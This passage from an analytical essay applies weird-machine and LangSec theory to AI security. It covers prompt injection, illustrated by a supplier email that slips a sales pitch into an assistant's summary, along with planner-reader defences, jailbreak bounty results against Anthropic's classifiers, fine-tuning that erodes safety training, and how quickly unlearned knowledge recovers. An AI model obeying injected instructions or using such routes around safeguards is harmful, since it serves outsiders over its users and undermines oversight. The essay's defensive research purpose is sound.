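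The other part of Dullien's theory, the security property, is easier to apply. The owner of a photo service can declare that its classifier must not solve spam puzzles for strangers, and a frame can make the classifier solve them. But then the attack breaks a security property without putting the classifier in a weird state, so it is closer to a flaw in the design of the intended machine than to an exploit in Dullien's sense.

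### What the source language could be

*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* defines an exploit as an attack on a compiled program that no context in the source language could reproduce. Applying this definition to a classifier first requires specifying what the source language is.

If the intended machine is the code that defines the network, together with its weights, which is the obvious choice, then nothing counts as an exploit. A framed picture is legitimate input to that source program, which gives it the same label as the compiled instructions running on a processor.

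Alternatively, the labelled photographs could be the source program, with training as the compiler. They show what the developers wanted more directly than the weights do, but they do not define how the classifier should respond to a picture outside the set. The nearest equivalent is undefined behaviour in C, and under the definition, no behaviour of the compiled program matches undefined behaviour. By that rule, any response to a new picture would be an exploit, even a correct label for a new photograph of an ostrich, although people train classifiers to label new pictures.

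A third possibility is to make the source language the task itself, so that a context can supply only photographs of the 1,000 kinds of thing. A framed picture of three squares produces "white shark", but so does a photograph of a shark, so no single run reveals an exploit. In the timing attack on a password, a whole set of runs reveals one. That doesn't work here, even though the framed pictures nearly always give the right count, because a source context could count the squares itself and then send a photograph of the animal that stands for the answer.

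The definition doesn't limit how much computation the context does, but the purpose of reprogramming is to save computation. Neekhara and colleagues rejected a more powerful program, a full translation model, because it would have needed about as much computation as a new classifier. A definition that captured reprogramming would have to limit source contexts to operations that need little computation, such as pasting a picture into a fixed border.

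### Unintended computer or reused measurements

In the looser sense, where a weird machine is any unintended computer that inputs can program, a reprogrammed classifier can reasonably be called one. Its owner did not mean it to count squares, and changing the frame changes what it computes. The labels can be arbitrary, and the new pictures need not resemble the old ones.

But the classifier is a limited computer. Each frame is a complete program for one task, found by training, and the experiments produced no weird instructions that an attacker could combine into new programs. The output is a label, so the attacker would need ordinary code to build it into another picture before a second frame could use it. The first cache gates needed similar help from ordinary code. A single pass through the network also does a fixed amount of computation. Elsayed and colleagues expected attackers to be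 able to do more with networks that process sequences and have some form of memory, since these can be Turing-complete. An attacker would only need inputs that reliably trigger the few counter operations that Turing-completeness requires.

The other interpretation is that an image classifier is a general measuring instrument. To recognise 1,000 kinds of thing, it has to measure edges, textures and shapes, and a new user can apply these measurements to many other tasks by reading them differently. Li and colleagues' results are strong evidence for this, since an untrained program and a better way of reading the scores beat 200 passes of training on most tasks. The surnames that became questions with "Who" in them also fit, because the program was using distinctions the network had already learned.

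The shuffled digits count only against the idea that the new pictures must look like the old ones, though Elsayed and colleagues thought they counted against this reading. Ten kinds of scattered dots are still ten different patterns, and a network that measures many things may well respond differently to each. The same is true of a network with random weights, which measure nothing in particular but usually produce different responses to two different pictures. For tasks such as recognising flowers or pets, the second reading is the better explanation.

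This explanation is incomplete for the house numbers, where training the input raised accuracy from 56.5% to 85.7% in the larger network. A developer who examined only the network's responses to ordinary input would have seriously underestimated what outsiders could get from it with a different input.

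## A language model that takes instructions and data in one stream

Elsayed and colleagues had to train a special frame before an image classifier would count squares. A language model will perform a new task if someone describes it in a sentence, and its developers intended this use. Its weights stay the same whether it is translating a letter or checking a sum, so the text it receives determines which computation it runs. That text also contains the data for the computation.

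A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the text so far, called the prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Ordinary software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. In an application, the prompt usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task needs, such as emails or web pages.

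Dullien's idea that any input is a program was a new way of looking at most software, but it describes the normal use of a language model. Unlike the classifier, the model can also use its earlier output as memory, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

### One network for every program

A single network of fixed size can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Ask, and it shall be given* by designing such a network, without training it. Their network is a Transformer, the type behind most language models, which can look up earlier tokens in the text at every step.

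The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. An instruction can stop the machine, move one cell left or right on a tape, write a 0 or a 1, or jump to another instruction depending on the digit in the current cell. The network writes down every step as it runs the program. It computes the machine's current state from this record, which is its only memory.

In symbols, for every computable function φ there is a prompt π such that, for every input *x*,

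readout(generate(π · tokenize(*x*))) = φ(*x*).

Here tokenize converts the input into tokens, the dot joins them to the prompt, generate runs the network until it stops, and readout extracts the answer from the record. Tokenize and readout are too simple to perform the main computation.

The input uses the same tokens as the record. The tokenizer, a small program outside the network, writes the input as steps that never happened, in which the machine moves along its tape and writes the input's digits. The input 01 becomes eleven such steps. The network would then continue from the twelfth instruction, so the tokenizer adds a false jump back by eleven, and the program starts from the beginning with the input already on the tape. Anyone who could add raw tokens at this point could instead record a jump back by ten, and the program would start from its second instruction. Even in this idealised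 network, only the tokenizer's encoding prevents the input from acting as a command.

The proof makes generous assumptions:

- **Memory.** The record can grow without limit, and the network can look back at all of it. Real models can process only a limited stretch of text at once, called the context window.
- **Precision.** The network's arithmetic is exact, or at least keeps more digits as the record grows. The network finds the right earlier token by comparing scores, and for a record of *I* tokens the proof guarantees a gap between scores only of the order of 1/*I*⁵. For 1,000 tokens that is about 10⁻¹⁵, while an ordinary 32-bit number keeps about seven significant digits. The network also attends only to the highest-scoring tokens, whereas real models mix in all the others.
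- **Loops.** The network can run for as long as the program needs. A computation of *t* steps takes it at most about *t* log *t* steps. If it had to answer at once, it could not even tell whether a long input contains an odd or even number of 1s.

### A trained model as a table of rules

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini made Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model Google had already trained and released, imitate a Lag system. A Lag system is a very simple kind of computer that dates from 1963. Each of its rules looks at the first few symbols of a string, adds something to the end and deletes the first symbol. If every rule copies the first symbol to the end, *abc* becomes *bca* and then *cab*, so the rules go through the whole string again and again. Rules that also add marks to the symbols can keep track of where a Turing machine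 is on its tape.

Schuurmans and colleagues translated a known universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules that each look at two symbols. Only 16 of the rules add two symbols to the string, and without them the string could never grow and the system would not be universal.

They put all the rules into one fixed prompt, added two symbols from the string, and checked that the model gave the right output in all 2,027 cases. Every step of a simulation is one of these cases, so the check covers computations of any length, as long as the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. To ensure this, they always took the most probable token and fixed any remaining randomness.

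Here, the language model receives only the rules and two symbols at a time, whereas in a normal conversation it continues the latest text. Ordinary software stores the string, moves along it from the beginning and adds each reply to the end. The procedure is extremely slow, because moving the Turing machine one cell to the right on a string of *n* symbols takes at least *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n* calls to the model, which is nearly a million for 100 symbols.

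The arrangement matters more than the model, since Schuurmans and colleagues also proved that it can make even a 4-gram model universal. A 4-gram model is only a table of which word follows each sequence of three. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini could apply 2,027 short rules without a mistake, but is little evidence of what else it can compute. Schuurmans and colleagues expected the same result for almost all released language models but had not checked any others. They also conjectured, but could not prove, that nearly every network with random weights is already a universal computer and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people.

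Neither result is about a trained model in ordinary use, which has a limited context window, rounds its numbers and often picks tokens partly at random. The proofs do not establish which prompts will work on such a model or how reliably. Turing-completeness is also a poor measure of danger here, as it was for the program loader. A person who writes the whole prompt can ask the model for what they want, so the security problem starts when someone else writes part of the prompt.

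### An email that changes its own summary

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email from a supplier. The email says that a delivery has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, and that any assistant summarising the message should mention the supplier's spring sale. The application puts the user's request and the email into one prompt. If the assistant mentions the sale because the email asked it to, the supplier's prompt injection has worked. A prompt injection is text in a model's data that the model follows as if it were an instruction.

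This resembles the database attack, in which "0 OR true" became part of a query, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the Centre's technical director for platforms research, explained that a program can send a database the query and the user's value separately, and the database will then never interpret the value as part of the query. A language model has no equivalent, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Marking the email as data, or training the model to give instructions priority over it, adds a distinction that the technology does not make by itself.

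David C therefore proposed treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special rights that an outsider tricks into using those rights for the outsider. The assistant is such a deputy because it can write in the user's summary and the supplier can't. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argued that the risk in a language model will probably never disappear, so developers should limit what a misled model can do and should not use one where the remaining risk is unacceptable. He also repeated a rule from a public discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party.

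He is right about current models, but he has not shown, or claimed to show, that the problem can never be solved. In Qiu and colleagues' network, the input does not act as a command because a reliable program encodes it first. Researchers have tried to get similar protection from trained models. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes one such system, StruQ, which puts instructions and data in separate channels and uses a model trained to follow only the instructions. But training only makes the model tend to respect the boundary, and nobody can inspect the weights to confirm that it always will. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an open question whether anyone can build a practical language model that provably keeps instructions and data apart.

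The large companies have worked on both the model and the system around it. According to David C, Microsoft found that marking the data sections of a prompt made injection harder. OpenAI relies on a chain of command, which gives every instruction an authority level and tells the model to put higher levels first. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can never cover all possible behaviour and that a model can learn the right behaviour for the wrong reasons. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the company revised its list of sources of risk in October 2026, and the list now includes manipulation by third parties.

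Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich took another approach in 2025 with a system called CaMeL, which leaves the model as it is and restricts what injected text can cause. *AutoDojo* (2026) explains the reason for such designs. Filters and specially formatted prompts make it harder for an injection to look like a legitimate instruction, but they do not change what counts as one. Restrictions on the agent's actions still work when an injection succeeds in misleading the model. (An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending a message, by calling software tools.)

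### A plan written before anyone opens the email

CaMeL uses the idea behind a parameterised database query, where the command is complete before the untrusted value arrives. Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the supplier's latest email and put the delivery date in their calendar. A system of this kind would work as follows:

1. A planner, which is a language model that receives only the user's request, writes a short program. The program fetches the email, gets a summary from it, gets a date from it, adds a calendar entry for that date and shows the summary.
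2. A reader, which is a language model that cannot call any tools, processes the email and returns the summary and the date.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It keeps track of where each value came from and checks each action against a policy before carrying it out.

The sentence about the spring sale reaches only the reader. It can affect the values that the reader returns, but it cannot add a line to the program, because the planner finished writing before anyone opened the email. If the email contained an instruction to forward the message to all the user's contacts, the assistant would not forward it, because the program has no line for forwarding.

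This design limits the damage if the reader is misled, much as CHERI's compartments limit the damage if part of an ordinary program is compromised. *The Framing Gap* (2026) found that a simplified version, which only separated the planner from the reader, stopped a group of injections that had got past both a separate input channel and a model trained to resist them.

The supplier can still get the line about the sale into the summary. It can also give a false delivery date, which the interpreter would enter in the calendar as instructed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes more generally that hostile data can corrupt the values passed to tools even if the agent never follows an outside instruction. Control-flow integrity has the same limitation, which is why it would have missed the attack on the linked-list server.

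The plan also has to be complete before the assistant reads the data. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the supplier requests by email, the planner cannot know which tools to call. The assistant could do the job only by letting the email determine its actions. Separating trusted from untrusted text cannot make this safe, because the user's request itself gives the supplier authority.

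*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (November 2026) points out that CaMeL and similar systems offer guarantees only relative to policies written in advance, and raises the question of where those policies should come from. One of these systems, Fides, labels each value by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. The labels spread to everything computed from the value, so they can also block harmless actions, and other researchers have looked for less strict ways to track the flow of information. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) lists three more systems, DRIFT, ACE and PFI, that keep the planner away from outside text.

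Researchers often compare these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. It measures how many tasks an agent completes and how often injections succeed. Progent, a defence that limits which tools an agent may use, cut the success rate of injections on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). That figure means little without the number of tasks completed, since an agent that did nothing would also block every injection. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) notes that defences which let an agent complete more tasks under attack often let more injections succeed as well, which makes them hard to rank.

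### Parsing what the model produces

A related answer from LangSec is to treat the model's output as untrusted input to the next program. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, their slides for the 2025 LangSec workshop, von Hippel and Miyazono reported that 21.2% of AI products prompt a model for output in a fixed format and 32.7% let it use tools. Programs then act on that output, often with very little checking.

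In one example, a user asks about a customer whose name contains a second database command. The model copies the name into its query, the database runs both commands, and the user receives the company's secret keys. This is an ordinary SQL injection that passes through a language model. A parameterised query would prevent it if the model supplied only the customer's name, but here the model writes the whole command.

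Von Hippel and Miyazono made four proposals:

- verified parsers for the common output formats
- isolated environments, by default, for parsers that developers write themselves
- a language for stating which tool calls are allowed, with software to enforce it
- safe subsets of languages such as SQL, so that a model could, for example, look up a customer but not read other tables

The first proposal is the closest to traditional LangSec, but developers want some formats that the parsers LangSec recommends cannot fully check. One example in the slides is a reply that contains a piece of code and a list of the packages it uses. A LangSec parser can check that both entries are present and well formed, but not, in general, that every package in the code also appears in the list, because matching arbitrary names across a text requires more than a context-free grammar. The program has to compare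 the code with the list in a second check after parsing.

In the supplier example, a strict format would help with the calendar. If the reader can return only a date, no sentence from the email can reach that field, though a wrong date would still pass. CaMeL's interpreter also records that the date came from the supplier, so a cautious policy could require the user to confirm it. The format would be almost no use for the summary, because a summary is free text and the format would allow a line about a spring sale.

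### What OpenAI's Model Spec specifies

An analyst would need to know the assistant's intended machine to say that the email put the assistant into a weird state. Nobody had written one for the image classifier beyond "take a picture, return a label", but there are documents that describe the intended behaviour of language models. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024 and reorganised it around five values on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

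Parts of the document resemble an engineering specification. It has hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, and defaults, which they can. Most of the hard rules are prohibitions, like the security properties in Dullien's theory. But one requires the model to avoid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks, and a program couldn't check compliance with that rule as it can check whether a server has printed a secret.

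Other parts are meant to leave room for judgement. In March 2026 OpenAI described its "decision rubrics", which help a model decide unclear cases "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". Under the rubric for side effects, the model should avoid irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal and prevent bad surprises, and balance this against finishing quickly. Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear old newsletters out of a full mailbox. Deleting them frees space but may be irreversible, archiving them is reversible but may free no space, and asking first takes the user's time. The rubric does not weight these considerations, so it does not determine which of the three the assistant should do.

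The October version requires more judgement from models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should be able to act well in situations their instructions do not explicitly cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz welcomed its longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and noted that the five values often conflict. In one passage he quotes, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this, but should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made.

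Whether the model should raise it depends on the user, the recipient and what happened between them, and most of this may be missing from the conversation. The same reply to the same words could be helpful to one person and intrusive to another. The document also applies this approach to instructions from developers and OpenAI, "including those in this document", so a reader also has to interpret the specification according to its spirit.

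Dullien's definition needs an abstraction mapping from real states to intended ones. For the password server, anyone can look at the memory and work out which pairs it holds. But two careful readers of the Model Spec could disagree about whether a language model's reply is allowed, and the document gives no procedure for settling the matter. It therefore does not define a set of allowed states. The password server's intended machine was also large, but a few exact rules described it completely.

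OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings to settle the difficult ones. OpenAI also doubts that explicit rules can capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour. A complete list of correct replies would defeat the purpose of a system that people use for requests nobody foresaw.

Examples make the boundaries clearer. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, published test scenarios for the Model Spec, which they call a living document because new cases that need a rule keep turning up. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October version was that many of its new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they do not show what the model should do when considerations conflict. An analyst would most need examples of such conflicts to define the boundary of the intended machine.

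Even the supplier's email is an unclear case. A model that writes "The supplier's spring sale has begun" may be obeying an instruction or accurately reporting the email's contents. An email that only announced the sale, with no request to any assistant, could lead to the same summary. Under the compiler-based definition, the injection would then not be an exploit, because an attacker limited to honest emails could have produced the same behaviour.

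Actions are easier to specify than text. A developer can require that the assistant add a calendar entry only when the user has asked for one, and an interpreter can enforce this rule without a definition of a good summary. The rule is a security property in Dullien's sense, and it holds even if the model's intended machine cannot be defined. There is no comparable rule for the summary, though the user may rely on it just as much.

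## Filters, safety training and removal of knowledge in language models

A rule about calendar entries works because ordinary software can block an action. If the harm lies in the text itself, such as instructions for making a weapon, there is no later action to block. Developers therefore train models to refuse such requests, screen prompts and answers with filters, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Refusal training and filters block some ways of getting the instructions, but the model may still be able to write them for anyone who finds another way.

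### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects a model's existing skills, using small networks whose skills they knew exactly. They wrote some skills directly into a network's weights with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into a network, and trained other networks on strings generated from an artificial grammar.

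In the main experiment, a network first learned to count the a's in a string, and fine-tuning then taught it to count the b's. In one version, every fine-tuning example had exactly one more b than a, as in *ababb*, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one. Given *aab*, such a network would answer three, although the string has only one b.

Jain and colleagues called such an addition a wrapper. After they fine-tuned a network gently, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and reduced its performance on the new task. They could also still read the number of a's from the network's inner layers, even though the network no longer output it.

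After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, they trained the networks on the original task again. Networks whose original training included a fair amount of counting b's recovered that skill in 100 to 1,000 steps. Networks whose original training included almost none, and which had relied on the shortcut, needed about 3,000. A network that had originally learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and learned it only when each step made larger changes to the weights. Compared with that network, the first group had a large head start and the second a modest one. Fine-tuning with larger changes also altered the networks' inner workings more, so the thin wrapper results from the gentle fine-tuning common in practice and may not occur with every kind.

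The researchers repeated the test with small language models that write short stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop using plot twists, using three methods, each at two strengths. Four of the six resulting models still put a twist in 31% to 69% of their stories. The other two did so in 12%, the same rate as a control model that had never trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, one of these two models used them in 56% of its stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

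Nobody could have told the two models apart by counting twists before that extra training. For this reason, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that standard tests of behaviour cannot give enough assurance that widely used systems are safe. Most safety training changes the examples a model learns from, so it affects the model's internal structure only indirectly.

Fine-tuning can also undo safety training in models that people use. *DataShield* (2026) describes fine-tuning two families of downloadable models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. This severely weakened the safety training of Qwen2.5 but had no obvious effect on Llama 3. Leaving out the 20% of examples most likely to weaken safety training helped, but some models still became much less safe. A business that adapts a model to its own work could therefore unintentionally weaken the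 model's safety training.

### What no filter can guarantee

A filter in front of a language model acts as a recognizer, although nobody has a grammar for acceptable requests. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, there are language models for which no filter much faster than the model can tell all harmful prompts from innocent ones.

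The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that is quick to seal but takes a set amount of computation to open, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have good candidates but no proof that they are secure.

The theorem also makes assumptions about the filter:

- It runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and would then need a filter of its own.
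- Its designers may try prompts on the model beforehand, but the filter cannot use the model's weights or internal activity while it is working.
- It has to let innocent prompts through, and there are many possible innocent prompts. Otherwise it could simply block everything.

Ball and colleagues designed the model in their proof, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that any company has released one. It does not apply to a filter that reads the model's activations or does as much computing as the model. Two other theorems drop the limit on the filter's speed, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key.

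Ball and colleagues also proved a result about filters that check answers. It holds even if the filter runs longer than the model, but the proof uses a specially constructed standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. The result covers harm that nobody can easily recognise by reading the text. Business plans with damaging consequences might fit this description, but most of the answers that companies now try to block do not.

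They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This follows from the proofs as a claim about guarantees for every model, but the proofs do not show that a filter for one particular model must fail. Similarly, comparing grammars is undecidable in general, but people can still prove that two particular parsers agree. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have often become real ones. In 2016, for example, thieves used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network. This is a good reason to distrust promises of perfect filtering, but it is not evidence about how well current filters perform.

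Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already used the theory of computation to argue that filters are limited. Language models can write programs, and a company may want to block the malicious ones. By Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result on deciding whether a program stops, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No filter can therefore correctly judge from the text of every program whether it is harmful.

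Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory and does not strictly apply to real computers and texts of limited length. They still think the practical problem is very hard, and point to the difficulty of detecting viruses.

Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible way a user requests, such as by encrypting it, and the filter has no information about which rewritings the user can reverse. Then any harmless-looking answer might be a rewritten harmful one, and a filter that has to catch every such answer must block either everything or nothing.

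The standard in this argument is demanding, because an answer counts as forbidden if it could be a disguise, however unlikely that is. The argument also assumes that the model rewrites its answers without mistakes and that the filter reads only the answer. A filter that also reads the request has much more evidence.

Glukhov and colleagues argued that a person can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and then combine them, which no check on a single answer would catch. An allowlist of approved inputs and answers would prevent unexpected behavior but would make the model much less useful. The researchers recommended treating this as a computer security problem, with tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

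### Anthropic's classifiers

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give answers it is supposed to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. They reasoned that someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed help with many steps to make a chemical or biological weapon, so a single answer would matter much less.

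Their system puts two additional language models around the main one. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples it generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Updating the defence for a new danger means changing the list and generating new examples.

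To test a prototype, the company invited 405 people to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with a similar level of detail.

One reported attack at first seemed to succeed. Investigation showed that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answer, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user.

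The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version. It tested this version automatically, whereas the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype. The new version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and required 23.7% more computing. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that people in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

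Defences often do worse when testers adapt their attacks to each one. In 2025, researchers who tested this way overcame most of the published defences they tried. Milad Nasr presented the work at Stanford in June 2026.

Anthropic also adapted its defence. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that the earlier design was weak because its classifier checked the answer without reading the question, and some answers look harmful only alongside the question. They tested three replacements. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

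| System | Computing cost, earlier design = 100 | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier first, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe of the model's activations first, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

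The probe in the final system estimates whether the conversation is harmful from a weighted sum of the model's activations. It adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations. In a month of real use, it passed about 5.5% of conversations to the stronger classifier. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the combination worked better than either alone.

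The main theorem of Ball and colleagues rules out a kind of external filter. It does not apply to Anthropic's best system, which uses a probe inside the model, but this doesn't make the probe provably safe.

The newer design clearly uses far less compute. It is probably also more secure, but that is less certain. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found between three and four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The comparison is also uncertain because the four systems guarded different models.

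In an estimated 1,736 hours of official testing, no participant found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Participants in the official test of the system in the table's third row also found none, but experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. As with crashes and exploits, a failed search shows only that those people did not succeed in the time they spent.

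A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Two jailbreaks that worked against the earlier design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference suggests that someone could find a jailbreak that gets past the filter and reduces accuracy less.

These classifiers are mitigations in Dullien's sense. They make forbidden answers much harder to get but leave the model's knowledge unchanged. They work only while the company runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who can download the weights can run the model without the classifiers and fine-tune it as they like.

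### Unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a finished model. If it worked fully, it would protect even downloadable models. RMU, a widely used method, trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations close to a random pattern, while other text produces the usual ones.

Unlearning appears to work until someone trains the model again. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tested models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Immediately after unlearning, a model was much worse at predicting medical text than models trained on data with the medical content removed. But its performance recovered almost at once when it was trained on medical articles. The largest unlearned model needed only one thirteenth as much text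 to recover as the most thoroughly filtered model.

This is to be expected from Jain and colleagues' work on wrappers, because a thin layer over the knowledge can suppress it completely in ordinary use and still be easy to remove.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

The alternative is never to teach the model the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. Another version, in the final stage of training, kept flagged documents that a small classifier judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as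 training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the original set, always picking the longest answer gave the correct one 46% of the time, so they discarded questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the remaining questions and about as well on general tests.

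The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after training. Earlier researchers had consistently undone such methods within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly defeated circuit breaking, an unlearning method that redirects a model's activations on forbidden subjects, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

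In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and anyone able to do that could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the greater obstacle. The test questions and documents they used, which another group had prepared, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. They don't know how much data an attacker would need.

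They also tried to strengthen the protection by training models on documents with false biology. This did not help and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the documents taught them enough about the subject to guess better.

Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, because a document on another subject may contain a few useful medical sentences. Their largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about one 30th. Removing words and phrases reduced scores on two medical exams to about the level of guessing, lowered biology scores slightly, and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

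Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn when to refuse questions about a subject even after material on it has been filtered from the training data. Some researchers had worried that the model would need to understand the subject to do this. After a little refusal training, the model with the finer filter refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model whose filter removed whole documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

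Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further in November 2026. They removed medical documents from the training data, and then used some of these documents to train the model in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical articles an attacker would need before the model predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The results for models with about a billion weights were:

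| Protection | Medical text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Medical documents removed | 100,000 tokens |
| Medical documents removed, then unlearning | 150,000 tokens |
| Medical words and phrases removed | 230,000 tokens |
| Medical documents removed, with reverse training throughout | 2,090,000 tokens |

Reverse training also did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than unlearning or the finer filter. Its advantage over removing documents grew with model size, from about three times in the smallest models to about 20 times in the largest. But when the researchers continued the attack for longer, the models with reverse training and those with the finer filter did about equally well on medical questions.

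A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and even two million is only about one ten-thousandth of these models' training text. Both figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi asked when a filtered model could predict medical writing as well as an unfiltered one, which may depend partly on vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a much larger model could answer specialist questions. The subjects also differ, since medicine is a huge field with plenty of published text that an attacker could use.

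*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers left out data on viruses and tested how well models with three billion weights could rank the results of laboratory experiments, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. On viral proteins, the filtered model scored 0.116 below an unfiltered one. Fine-tuning both models on a mixture of viral and other data reduced the gap to 0.063. When the researchers instead trained the filtered model on the withheld data, no measurable gap remained.

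Filtering the training data thus makes an attacker find the missing data and pay for the training, but the network can still learn. All the evidence on removal comes from experiments on models with at most 6.9 billion weights, which are much less capable than the leading commercial ones. Nobody has proved that any of these methods removes a skill permanently, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that tests like theirs establish only the least an attacker can do. The theorems on filters cover every filter of a certain kind, but only for specially designed models or under idealised assumptions. Anthropic's results concern large commercial models, but its classifiers are not meant to remove anything from them.

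### Knowledge that arrives in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research articles on the removed subjects and asked each one with and without the article's summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one.

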